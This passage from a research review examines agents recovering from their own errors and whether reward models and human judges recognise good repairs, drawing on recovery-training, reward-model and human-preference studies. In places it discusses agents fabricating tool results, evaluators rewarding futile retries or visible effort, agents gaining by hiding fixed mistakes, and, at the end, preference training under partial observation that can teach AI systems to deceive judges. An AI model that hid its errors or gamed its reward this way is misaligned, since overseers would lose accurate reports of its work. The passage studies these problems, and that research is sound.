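Noticing the error helped little. A language model judged from each agent's early reasoning after the takeover whether the agent had recognised a problem in the previous work. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent had noticed and 12.2% when it hadn't. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44% of the errors when it took over after five steps, the highest rate any of the six agents reached on its own failures, but completed none of those tasks. Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the damaged data as it was, or repaired only some of the consequences. The comparison probably understates the value of noticing, since an agent that noticed later in the run counted as unaware, but it still suggests that a warning alone wouldn't be enough.

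*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that tests newer models, offers similar evidence. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries unaided and 27% when given a repair plan, so it still failed in most cases even with the plan.

### Training on recoveries, with a control

Hu and colleagues also made a training set of 8,577 recoveries from 377 other tasks. The base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, continued failed runs with the help of hints. The first hint identified the wrong step. If eight attempts failed, the next hint added the evidence that contradicted the step, and after eight more failures a third one identified the affected data. A teacher model had one attempt if all of these failed. The first continuation that passed the automatic check of the final result became the training example, with the hint removed. The model then trained for one pass through the data on

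loss = −log π(recovery | task, history containing the mistake).

As in the coding experiments, the mistake is part of the input and the model learns only to produce what follows. This resembles the preferred half of a comparison between R and F from the toy task. Training doesn't need a rejected continuation because the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1, so raising the repair's probability lowers the total probability of the others.

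Any extra practice on these tasks might have helped, so the control experiment matters most. In it, the researchers trained the same base model on an equal number of tokens from successful runs of the same workflows, all started from a clean state. The table gives percentages. Its first three columns of results come from takeovers of the base model's own failures, averaged over the takeover points, and "solved" means the task was solved in at least one of three tries.

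| Training data | Noticed the error | Partial credit | Recovered and solved | MyPCBench solved, clean start | Odysseys solved, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Training on recoveries raised error awareness by 15.3 points, while training on successful runs raised it by 3.7. Training on recoveries also improved performance from a clean start much more, even though the successful runs were closer to what a clean start requires. This was also true on Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites outside the training environment. Practice at repairs should help with ordinary tasks because an agent that begins cleanly soon makes mistakes of its own. Zhao and colleagues found that most successful coding runs include a repair.

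The effect on full recovery was much weaker. The trained model completed only 1.9% of the tasks, and none when it started 20 or more steps after the root cause. It did better when it took over other agents' failed runs. It completed 16.6% of Kimi-K3's failed runs when it started right after the root cause, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself, but this advantage was gone by 15 steps. Training on recoveries taught the model to notice errors and make progress, but it still rarely finished the repair.

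The control also doesn't account for which model produced the runs. The teacher model made 3,350 attempts at states where the base model had failed with every hint, so it may have produced a sizeable share of the recoveries. Some of the improvement could come from copying a better agent, regardless of the starting state. This seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in error awareness, but a comparison in which the same model produced both sets of runs would settle the question.

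*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) provides a second comparison with a fixed amount of data, for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Success after an error was 12.1% without recovery data and 22.1% with it. Recoveries that finished the task within five steps of the error state accounted for most of the gain, bringing success to 20.7% on their own. On OSWorld, the improvement was smaller, from 18.5% to 21.4%.

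### ReTerm

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to command-line agents. Their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted a large set of tasks inside virtual machines. They saved each machine's state after the attempt, before running the tests, so that the tests couldn't alter it. If the attempt failed, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued from the saved state with access to the full history. They told it that the attempt had failed but not which tests it had failed.

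The stronger model had instructions to inspect what the failed attempt had left behind, work out the task's requirements again, diagnose the failure, and decide what to keep, repair or discard. Four filters removed recoveries that failed the task's tests, contained malformed messages, broke an explicit rule in the task, or repeated a failing action without changing anything. Simple rules flagged possible cases of the last two problems, and another language model decided which to remove. About 10,000 recoveries remained.

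The base model was trained on 6,000 of them without the detailed instructions, and the loss again covered only the recovery. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 25.8%. Further reinforcement learning on final results, including restarts from the agent's own failed runs, raised it to 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for standard GRPO. Both versions used the same pass-or-fail reward, so the difference is fairly direct evidence that the choice of starting states matters.

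The supervised result is harder to interpret, because Xie, Feng and colleagues didn't include a control trained on ordinary successful runs. The full training also raised accuracy on a 2025 mathematics competition, which has no environment to repair, from 73.3% to 93.3%, so some of the gain on terminal tasks may reflect a general improvement in reasoning. During this training, a short prompt also tells the model that its previous attempt failed, so it gets less practice at noticing errors than the model in CUA-Recovery did. Even after the full training, the model trained this way recovered from at most 32% of errors in every category except mistakes in using commands.

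These results matter for the dispute about rewards because supervised recovery data works without preference labels. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Xie, Feng and colleagues asked anyone to compare two runs or trained a preference-based reward model. They needed error states, something able to continue from them and a way to check the result. If the check is reliable, researchers don't have to decide whether people judge runs by partial return or by regret, or how much reward to give an undo.

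### When more practice stops helping

More recovery data doesn't always help. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a simulated-robot competition, compared two versions of a policy for setting up a coffee station. The version trained with 70 human-operated recoveries had a mean score of 0.367, against 0.267 for the version without them, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.131). Across the project, recovery data and human corrections seemed most useful for undertrained models, and ordinary training later closed most of the gap. *PivotOPD* (2026) trains agents to recover from pivotal mistakes, and extending that training from one recovery turn to three lowered the score on household text tasks by 7.8%.

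Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found something similar when they varied how much of each expert run a terminal agent learned from. When the agent learned from the first 4,000 tokens, 61 of its successful runs included a recovery, and this rose to 82 with the first 12,000 tokens. Extending to 16,000 tokens raised the count only to 83, while the average length of those runs grew from 12.6 turns to 15.1. The agent seemed to have learned to keep trying after it was no longer useful.

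### Choosing which recoveries to keep

Defenders of preference learning can reply that someone still has to choose which recoveries to use. ReTerm's filters reject some recoveries that pass the tests, so they already apply a standard for what makes a good repair. A language model makes some of those decisions, and its judgments partly substitute for preference labels.

Such choices can matter a great deal. Every run that Lauffer and colleagues kept had passed the software's tests, but in some of them the agent had repeated the same action or read files over and over before succeeding. These made up only 8.5% of the runs for their 7-billion-parameter model. When they were left in, the model succeeded on 11% of a smaller set of bugs, compared with 17% when they were removed and 13.3% before this training.

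Still, choosing good training data doesn't always require human preferences. Lauffer and colleagues removed the repetitive runs with a rule that takes only a few lines of code. Dang and colleagues trained first on the beginnings of runs, then on the half of the longer continuations to which the partly trained model assigned the highest probability. This produced 122 successful attempts, compared with 110 when they trained on all the long runs.

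Even with such rules, a pass-or-fail check can accept a run in which the agent repaired nothing. In AppWorld, one of the environments in *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed left the original error in place. A check can also miss errors. Hu and colleagues tested their own checks by corrupting 17,857 values in candidate workflows. In 6,394 cases, the workflow's verifiers missed the damage, and only a comparison with the correct outputs and stored data revealed it. Hu and colleagues discarded the workflows that performed worst in this test, but some of the accepted recoveries may still contain hidden errors.

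The check also can't rank two repairs that both work. Suppose that after the mistake in the toy task, an agent takes another step away from the goal and comes back before undoing the original mistake. It reaches the goal in eight steps with a return of 2, while R takes six steps and has a return of 4. Both pass the check. The supervised loss is lowest when the model produces each repair as often as it appears in the training data, so if half the examples show the longer repair, about half the agent's repairs will be the longer one. Judges who follow the returns would choose R 88% of the time, and training on their choices would favour the shorter repair.

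Counting steps would be enough to rank that pair, but not every pair of repairs. An agent that has placed a wrong order could cancel it and place the correct one, or place the correct one without canceling the first. Skipping the cancellation takes fewer steps, and a check that looks only for the correct order would pass both repairs. Human rankings could separate the two, but only if the recovery data contained both. Hu and colleagues stopped at the first continuation that passed, so their method leaves only one accepted repair for each error state and no other to compare it to.

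## Whether reward models can recognise a good recovery

If reward models trained on preferences already score good recoveries above bad ones, comparing whole trajectories may be enough. If they don't, training an agent on their scores is unlikely to teach it to repair its mistakes, and there is a stronger case for scoring individual steps or having the agent practise recovering from error states. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this directly. On one, the best reward model picked the better recovery about three times in four, but on the other, the reward models did no better than guessing.

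### Whole runs with visible errors

Wang and colleagues built the first benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, from runs of tool-using agents. About 70% of the runs came from several language models attempting the same tasks with the same tools. A program made another 8% by inserting a fault, such as repeating a call that had just failed. For the remaining 22%, a language model made the text of a good run slightly worse, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged.

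Of the 1,171 pairs, 361 test recovery. The runs in these pairs contain an explicit setback, where a tool returns an error, an empty result or only part of what the agent asked for. Language models scored each run from 1 to 5 for how well the agent detected, diagnosed and fixed the setbacks. Retrying blindly earned a 2 and inventing a result earned a 1, but honestly offering an alternative could still earn a 5. Wang and colleagues took the median of three scores, had models review the cases where the scores differed by two points or more, and discarded any that remained unclear. They then paired a high-scoring run with a lower-scoring one, and kept the pair only if a separate comparison of the two runs also ranked the first one higher.

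The agent blindly retried in 27% of the rejected recovery runs, made up a result in 22%, gave up too soon in 19%, misdiagnosed the problem in 18% and ignored the error in 13%. Preferred and rejected runs have nearly the same average length, about 4,500 tokens (words or parts of words), so an evaluator would gain little by favouring longer or shorter runs.

Two people also judged 80 of the recovery pairs independently. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.75. If each person chose the two sides equally often, they agreed on about 87.5% of the pairs. The kappa doesn't measure whether they agreed with the language models' labels. They also followed the same scoring guide, so it doesn't show what they would have preferred without the guide.

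The table shows how often a selection of evaluators chose the preferred run. Some are reward models that score each run separately. Others are language models that read both runs and pick one. Each language model's figure is an average over both orders of presenting the runs.

| Evaluator | Method | Recovery pairs | Average over all task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scores each run | 75% | 66% |
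| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Compares both | 75% | 67% |
| Qwen-Plus | Compares both | 74% | 70% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scores each run | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | Compares both | 69% | 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Scores each run | 65% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Compares both | 59% | 61% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Scores each run | 49% | 53% |

The best score, 75.35%, came from a fairly small reward model trained on preferences between single responses. With 361 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the top three models are indistinguishable, but all are clearly better than guessing. This is good evidence for the simple view, because a reward model can apparently learn something about recovery without training on agents' runs. The preference data can't be the whole explanation, though, since the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on a different language model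 scored 10 points lower.

Wang and colleagues suggest that reward models like this one make use of explicit feedback such as error logs. That seems plausible, because if a failed call is followed by a different call and a useful result, the text shows that the agent recovered.

Skywork-Reward-V2 recognised recoveries well but wasn't the best at choosing runs in general. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used several evaluators to pick one of four attempts at each task in a separate tool-use benchmark. Always taking the first attempt scored 48.7, and choosing perfectly would have scored 61.5. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 52.1, about a quarter of the possible gain, while Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, about half of it.

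### Futile retries and long runs

Evaluators often fail to distinguish a retry that changes something from one that repeats the same failed call. Wang and colleagues found that they tend to reward any retry, even one that has no chance of working. An agent trained on such scores could learn to keep calling a service that is down. Wang and colleagues don't measure how common this pattern is, but blind retries are the largest group of rejected recovery runs, so rewarding them could account for a fair share of the errors.

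Evaluators make a similar mistake when a task needs no tools, often preferring an agent that makes unnecessary tool calls to one that answers directly. In both cases they reward visible effort, which is a poor guide to whether a repair worked.

Very long inputs cause a sharper drop in accuracy. Across all task types, accuracy is fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 several evaluators do worse than chance. The drop is steepest for language models that compare two runs, probably because they have to read both at once.

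No single run in the benchmark exceeds 30,000 tokens, and a typical recovery pair has about 9,000 in total. The longest group can therefore contain only pairs of unusual combined length, probably few of them, so this result should not be read as a collapse on long recoveries. When runs are sorted by number of turns instead, the language models that compare runs are still right 66% of the time above 30 turns, while the reward models that score runs separately fall to 52%. The two analyses therefore differ on which kind of evaluator does worse as length increases.

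Neither analysis provides much evidence about today's longest tasks. The median recovery run has 13 turns and the longest has 60, whereas a typical task in the new version of OSWorld takes more than 300 tool calls.

### The next action after a silent error

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) present a harder benchmark. It uses the 116 phone-app tasks in AndroidWorld, where a program checks the final result. They looked for the first error in each failed run, defined as the earliest action that didn't advance the task, and considered only errors that an agent could still repair. People found the errors in 80 cases. For another 312, a language model proposed errors in one pass and checked them in a second. On runs that people had already labelled step by step, about 91% of the steps this system flagged were labelled as errors, but it found only about half of the labelled errors.

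The benchmark can restore the phone to its state just before the error, just after it, or one action later, usually by replaying the recorded actions. A different agent can then take over. The benchmark can also test a reward model on a single decision, because several actions can start from exactly the same state.

For this test, Lim and colleagues restored a state and had five models each propose the next action. They carried out each proposal and let a fixed panel of twelve agents continue from the result. If S(a) is the number of agents that completed the task after action a, the preferred action is the one with the highest S and the rejected action the one with the lowest. They kept a pair only if

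S(preferred) − S(rejected) ≥ 2.

In the toy task, one model might propose undoing the mistake in R and another carrying on as in F. If nine agents succeed after the undo and four after carrying on, the undo is preferred by a margin of five. The labels therefore measure how much an action helps agents of this ability succeed, not how much it would help an agent that played perfectly.

The final set has 100 pairs, of which 72 start from a state that follows an error and 28 from an error-free state. Lim and colleagues trained reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on 64,000 or 128,000 pairs from UI-Genie, an existing collection of preferences between interface actions. They also ranked actions without a reward model, by the log-probability of an agent choosing each one. This makes sense under the regret model, where an action's log-probability under the best policy is proportional to its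 advantage.

| Scorer | UI-Genie pairs | All AndroidFlux pairs | After an error | Error-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 64,000 pairs | 90% | 49% | 44% | 61% |
| Reward model, 128,000 pairs | 92% | 52% | 49% | 61% |
| Likelihood under MAI-UI-8B | 74% | 60% | 60% | 61% |
| Likelihood under GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 74% | 59% | 57% | 64% |
| Likelihood under GUI-Owl-7B | 71% | 58% | 57% | 61% |
| Likelihood under Qwen3-VL-8B | 75% | 52% | 50% | 57% |

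The fall from 90% or more to about 50% is far too large to be due to chance. The differences among the scorers are much less certain. With 100 pairs, a score of 49% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 39% to 59%, and a score of 60% with one from about 50% to 69%. Even the best agent may be only slightly better than guessing, and this test can't establish that agents' likelihoods are better scorers than reward models.

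The labels are noisy too. Half the pairs have a margin of exactly two agents out of twelve. If two actions were equally good and each agent had a 50% chance of success after either one, their totals would still differ by two or more 54% of the time. Picking the best and worst of several proposals makes large gaps by chance even more likely. The noise is smaller if strong agents succeed and weak ones fail after either action. Some labels are probably still wrong, in which case even a perfect scorer would get less than 100%. The 20 pairs with a margin of four or more should be more trustworthy, but they make a very small test set.

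Another experiment with the benchmark suggests that the margins are small because one action often matters little when capable agents have plenty of steps left to correct it. Lim and colleagues started agents one action after the error, with that action taken from either a successful or a failed recovery. For errors after the third step, the action from a successful recovery raised the success rate by about 6 to 8 points. For earlier errors, it made no real difference (−1 point).

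Lim and colleagues also argue that the scorers complement one another, because on 82 of the 100 pairs at least one of five agents ranks the pair correctly, and adding a reward model raises this to 87. But if five scorers guessed independently, at least one would be right on about 97 pairs.

 The lower figure suggests that the agents tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them may help less than it appears.

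The result also provides little evidence about human preferences, because UI-Genie's labels didn't come from people choosing between actions. Rules checked some of the actions, and a program created errors by corrupting correct ones. A reward model can learn to spot an artificially wrong tap without learning what to do on a screen that an agent has already disrupted. People who watched real failures might provide more useful labels. Lim and colleagues nevertheless used one of these reward models to train an agent, which provides evidence about the agent's behaviour.

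### Why the two results differ

Many of the errors in AndroidFlux produce no warning, unlike those in Plan-RewardBench. In one of Lim and colleagues' examples, the date an agent needed, October 29, was already on the screen, but the agent moved the calendar on to November. In another, the agent entered 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35. The phone accepted both actions without warning. A scorer has to compare the screen with the task to detect such an error before it can tell which action would help.

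The evaluators in Plan-RewardBench also read the whole run, including what the tools returned after the attempted repair. In AndroidFlux, a reward model is given only the history and one proposed action, so it has to predict what will follow, as people must when they judge single actions by regret.

The labels also measure different things. Plan-RewardBench's labels reflect whether the agent behaved sensibly, while AndroidFlux's reflect whether agents then succeeded. Plan-RewardBench's scoring guide penalises repeating a failed call unchanged, even if the retry happens to work. Labels based on consequences would favour the retry if it led to more successes than the alternative. Language models wrote the Plan-RewardBench labels, and evaluators may share those models' ideas about what a good recovery looks like, including mistaken ones. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash come from the same families as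 the labelling models and scored only 69% and 67%, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

The reward models got only 61% of the error-free pairs in AndroidFlux right, so error states can't explain the whole drop. Although 28 pairs is a small sample, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would be very unlikely to score that low. Predicting consequences from a single action seems to be hard for these models even when nothing has gone wrong, which hints that this difference between the benchmarks matters most. Noisy labels lower the measured accuracy further. But the two benchmarks also differ in their reward models, their training data and whether the evidence is text or screenshots, so comparing them can't isolate one cause. Showing the same evaluators complete continuations of the AndroidFlux pairs would be more informative.

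### Adding failed runs to the training data

If artificial errors are part of the problem, adding real failures should help. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, tested this for robots. They trained a reward model on more than a million videos from 21 types of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. The model learns to predict how far the task has progressed at each frame, whether it has succeeded, and which of two videos does the task better. The total loss is

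loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss.

In an expert's video of T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T. This doesn't work for failures, where progress can rise and fall, so most failed runs are used in training only through comparisons. The comparisons, few of which required anyone to state a preference, rank a successful video above a failed or less successful one of the same task, a video of the requested task above one of a different task, and a video playing forwards above one in which part of the action runs backwards.

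Liang and colleagues measured the effect of each part by checking how well the model's final progress scores ordered failed, mediocre and successful runs. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

| Training | Simulated tasks: τ | Simulated tasks: gap | New real scenes: τ | New real scenes: gap |
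|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed runs | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

On the new scenes, a τ of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs were in the right order, if there were no ties. Comparisons helped even without failed runs, and adding failed runs helped further. The simulated results probably overstate the benefit of failed runs. The longer version of the paper, *Robometer* (2026), explains that the simulated failures were made by adding random noise to the actions in successful demonstrations, in both the training and test data. A reward model could therefore do well in simulation by recognising shaky movements. The real scenes are a better test, and the improvement there is still substantial.

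The longer version also compares two ways of learning from the pairs. Robometer normally takes both videos together as input and predicts which is better. When a version of it instead scored each video separately, using the Bradley–Terry loss, τ on the new scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.33. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the standard way of fitting reward models, not only from the labels. However, a direct comparison doesn't give a score for a single run, so Robometer still needs its progress predictions to train a robot.

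A reward model can rank runs correctly without giving helpful scores along the way. *Event2Reward* (2026) trained a robot reward model on progress and preferences, and the model ranked successful runs above failed ones more than 90% of the time. When its progress predictions served as rewards in four tasks, the area under the robots' evaluation curve averaged 19.4%, compared with 36.7% when training used relations between levels of progress instead of preferences. This gap supports the view that steps need separate attention.

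Robometer seems to detect some mistakes as they happen. In one example, its progress score rises as a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder, then drops sharply when the robot lets the marker fall. The score from RoboReward, a rival reward model, stays high. To score a recovery, a reward model must also raise its score again when the robot picks the marker up, and the example doesn't include that.

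The reversed videos could make this second half harder. They are the most valuable of the three kinds of comparison, since removing them lowers τ from 0.64 to 0.48. But undoing a mistake can look much like a video running backwards. A robot that has picked up the wrong cup should put it down again, which is roughly the reverse of picking it up. A reward model that has learned how close the robot is to its goal will score this as progress, but one that has learned only to give reversed movements low scores will penalise it. Liang and colleagues' rankings can't show which of these a model has learned, because they don't separate runs with repairs from the rest.

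The model also sees only eight frames of each video. A brief slip and its correction can fall between two frames, and the run will then look as if nothing went wrong. Missing the slip may be harmless if the robot only nudged a block out of place, but not if it cracked a plate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling limits the model's memory of important earlier events.

Robometer's clearest advantage over RoboReward is that it reports fewer false successes. In a task of putting a bowl on a table, both reward models judged when the robot had succeeded during training. RoboReward reported 51 successes, 45 of them false, often because the robot had moved the wrong object. Robometer reported 18, all of them real. Over 20 test attempts each, the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. In a second task, RoboReward often gave full marks when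 the robot had dropped the corn beside the pot, and the robot didn't improve. These errors closely resemble believing F's report in the toy task.

### A recovery against a clean success

Plan-RewardBench tests the toy task's comparison of R with F on whole runs with visible errors, and the 72 error pairs in AndroidFlux test it on the single action after a mistake. Plan-RewardBench also includes fabricated results, which touch on the case where F's report misleads the judge, but its evaluators can check those results against the tools' outputs. The false successes in the Robometer experiments are a more realistic case because the reward model has only the video.

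None of these tests properly covers the comparison of C with R, where both runs succeed. The error-free pairs in AndroidFlux resemble the step where C and R diverge, because they compare a better action with a worse one before anything has gone wrong, but they don't show how a reward model would score the two complete runs. Robometer's rankings place successful runs above mediocre ones, but a mediocre run may be one that never finished the task.

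*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) provides closely related evidence by comparing three robot reward models with people's rankings of real robot runs. The models matched people's rankings on 72% to 77% of pairs for simple pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% for tasks that required using a tool. The models scored flawed runs too highly. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and moves it to the table but knocks it into a bowl it was supposed to avoid, and all three models give the run a high score. In another, two of the models keep raising the score while nuts spill outside the plate.

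These robot reward models are too lenient about mistakes, whereas the process reward models that Yang and colleagues tested were too harsh, often rejecting maths solutions whose errors had been corrected. Reward models seem to have no general bias for or against recovery. How they judge it depends on what they learned to detect from their training data. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of real failures, and found that showing one of the models videos of failures before it scored a run brought its rankings closer to people's.

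A test of how a reward model compares C with R needs to check the size of the score gap as well as the ranking. In the toy task, C should lead R by only 2. A reward model that put C ahead by 8 would rank every such pair correctly, but its penalty for a repaired slip would be four times as large as it should be. The larger this penalty, the more an agent gains by hiding a mistake it has already fixed. A useful test would collect many choices between clean and recovered successes and check whether the reward model's score gap matches how often people prefer the clean one.

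## Whether people agree on good recovery and can see it

Even a reward model that matched people's choices perfectly would be only as good as those choices. When an agent recovers from a mistake, the quality of those choices depends partly on how much people still penalize it for the mistake.

### How much a repaired mistake counts

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 326 people and a robot arm that had to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Each person watched one of eleven videos, which showed a clean success, five different failures, and the same five failures followed immediately by a success. Before and after the video, they bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The most confident bet scored +5 if it was on the robot and −5 if it was on the coin. The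 table gives the average change in this score.

| What went wrong | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails to grip the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| It freezes | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| It puts a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| It puts a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| It puts a thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Nothing (clean success) | | +1.31 |

The five recoveries raised confidence by 1.10 points on average, almost as much as the clean success. A preregistered test found no significant difference among the six videos that ended in success (p = 0.543). But only about 30 people saw each video, so the true difference could be anything from about 1.7 points in favour of the clean success to 1.3 in favour of the recoveries. The mistake could still have made the gain in confidence moderately smaller.

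A bet is also narrower than a preference, because it only concerns whether the robot will succeed next time. In the toy task, someone could expect the agents behind C and R to be equally reliable and still prefer C because it is shorter. The experiment suggests that people don't take a repaired mistake as a sign that a robot is unreliable. This removes one possible reason for them to prefer C to R too strongly, but the experiment doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it.

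People may even be pleased to see a robot get past an earlier difficulty. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), 43% of people who used a coffee-making robot more than once reacted when it got a step right that had gone wrong before. One smiled and gave a thumbs up. This fits Dandekar and colleagues' idea that a judge values a success more after expecting a failure, though the robot succeeded on a new attempt rather than recovering within the same one.

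### Disagreement over which repair is better

An agent can often repair a mistake in several ways. If it posts a file of employee information in a public chat channel, it could just delete the message, or it could also check who still has access and explain the error to the people affected. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, studied how people choose between such repairs. A language model wrote 775 scenarios in which a computer agent had caused harm, along with recovery plans for each.

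Li and colleagues first asked 20 people to compare plans and explain their choices. They identified eight qualities from the explanations: comprehensiveness, focus, likelihood of success, speed, long-term resolution, avoidance of side harms, communication and respect for the user's autonomy. In the main study, 230 people rated plans on each quality from 1 to 5 and said which plan they would want the agent to carry out. This produced 1,130 labelled pairs.

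People tended to choose plans they had rated as fast and focused. With the other ratings held fixed, an extra point for speed raised the odds of choosing a plan by 29%, and an extra point for focus raised them by 28%. An extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by 27%. The other five qualities had no clear effect. Under this model, a plan that is one point ahead on both speed and focus but one point behind on comprehensiveness would be chosen about 70% of the time.

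The result for comprehensiveness is odd because the instructions defined it as how thoroughly a plan addresses all the harm. Taken literally, the result means that when two plans were otherwise equal, people preferred the one that left more harm in place. Li and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that thorough plans seemed complicated or slow. Still, a reward model trained on these labels could learn to favour partial repairs, and Hu and colleagues found that agents already often repair only some of the consequences of a mistake.

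The labels are also very noisy. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15. If they chose each side equally often, they agreed on 57.5% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The margin of error is about 8.5 points, so their agreement is barely distinguishable from chance.

Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in how much people value speed, thoroughness and autonomy. That is probably part of the explanation, but the kappa for recovery pairs in Plan-RewardBench was 0.75, with a detailed scoring guide and pairs already filtered for clear differences. Li and colleagues told their participants that there was no single correct answer. The participants also read plans that nobody had carried out, so they had to guess which would work, and different guesses would lower agreement too.

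Labels like these still contain some information. Suppose that on every pair the same share m of people would side with the majority. Two people then agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²,

which equals 0.575 when m is about 0.69. A reward model that always knew the majority view would match only 69% of individual labels, so a low score on such labels doesn't necessarily mean that a reward model is bad. It does mean that the model needs many labels to average out the noise, and 1,130 labels spread over hundreds of scenarios isn't many.

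How much each quality mattered also seemed to depend on the scenario. For example, autonomy mattered more in mental health support, and speed mattered more in urban traffic routing. This variation is a reason to learn from people's choices instead of fixing one set of weights for all recoveries.

### BackBench

Li and colleagues trained a small reward model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, on these labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten plans for each task, the reward model picked one, and Claude then carried it out. In a second version, GPT-4.1 picked the plan by comparing pairs of plans against a written rubric of the eight qualities. In a third, the agent had no separate planning stage.

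They compared the three on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks that each begin on a simulated desktop where the agent has already caused harm, such as leaking data or running a malicious program. The agent has either 15 or 50 steps to remedy the harm. Thirty people watched pairs of videos of the agents' attempts and chose the better one in each pair. A Bradley–Terry model converted these choices into Elo ratings.

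The version with the reward model finished 120 points above the plain agent and 45 above the rubric version, which corresponds to winning 67% and 57% of comparisons. The lead over the plain agent is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004), but the lead over the rubric version is within the margin of error. When a language model judged summaries of the same attempts, it preferred the rubric version about 60% of the time. These results provide little evidence that training on people's choices works better than writing down what they care about.

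Some of the 120 points may also come from having a plan at all, since the plain agent didn't get one. Having the agent carry out one of the ten plans at random would have shown how much the choice of plan contributed.

The training labels are for written plans, because Li and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people label complete attempts. The labels still helped when an agent carried out the plans, which is encouraging. But a written plan contains no slips, so the reward model had no examples of a repair that goes wrong halfway and then succeeds. BackBench doesn't test this either, because its judges had instructions to ignore failed attempts and count only the agent's completed actions.

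### Learning from when people step in

People also reveal what they think of a robot's behaviour by stopping it. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. One preference is easy to extract from a correction: the person prefers their own movement to what the robot was about to do. Both continuations start from the same state, as in the comparison of R with F.

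The steps before the correction are harder to interpret. Let V(t) be the value the person places on the robot's behaviour at time t, and suppose they step in at time c. The steady-decline hypothesis is that the behaviour looks worse at every step until they do:

V(t) > V(t + 1) for every t < c.

The peak-and-drop hypothesis is that it looks better and better until some time p, and then gets worse:

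V(t + 1) > V(t) for t < p, and V(t) > V(t + 1) for p ≤ t < c.

Each inequality becomes a preference pair, and a neural network learns V from all the pairs. Nobody records when the peak occurred, so training under the second hypothesis alternates between estimating p in each run and refitting V.

The second hypothesis draws on the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. The connection is fairly loose, because the rule describes how people judge an experience afterwards, while the hypothesis describes their opinion as they watch. The rule may matter more when people compare complete attempts. If it applies there, a successful ending would help R a lot, but one alarming mistake could count heavily against an attempt even if the agent fixed it quickly, while a long but harmless detour would count for little.

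Steady decline fitted the corrections better. When Wang and Fitzgerald used the learned values to predict how soon a person would step in, the average error was 0.94 seconds with steady decline and 1.11 seconds with peak-and-drop. When they used the values to infer the person's goal for the task, the divergence from the correct answer (zero is perfect) was 0.16 with steady decline and 0.24 with peak-and-drop, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Training with peak-and-drop involves estimating an extra unknown for each run, so it could do worse even if it describes people's opinions better.

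Neither hypothesis can represent a recovery. Suppose a robot makes a mistake, undoes it and makes it again, and then a person steps in. Under steady decline, the undo counts as making things worse. Under peak-and-drop, the peak can come just after the undo, but then the first mistake counts as an improvement. The data also include only runs that a person corrected, so they contain no examples of a robot that fixed its mistake without help. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned values to train a robot.

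### Judges who can't see the failure

People can miss a failure that happens in front of them. When Violette and colleagues showed people the robot throwing away the thermos, 42% considered it a success, although the bottle was still on the table. People who judge computer agents often see much less, sometimes only the agent's final message.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what preference training does in this situation. The judge sees some observations O(τ) of a run τ, but not the run itself. The judge therefore considers which runs could have produced those observations and how likely each one is, and averages their returns. If G is the true return, the apparent return is

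G_obs(τ) = the average of G(τ′) over runs τ′, weighted by the judge's belief given O(τ),

and the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with G_obs as the score.

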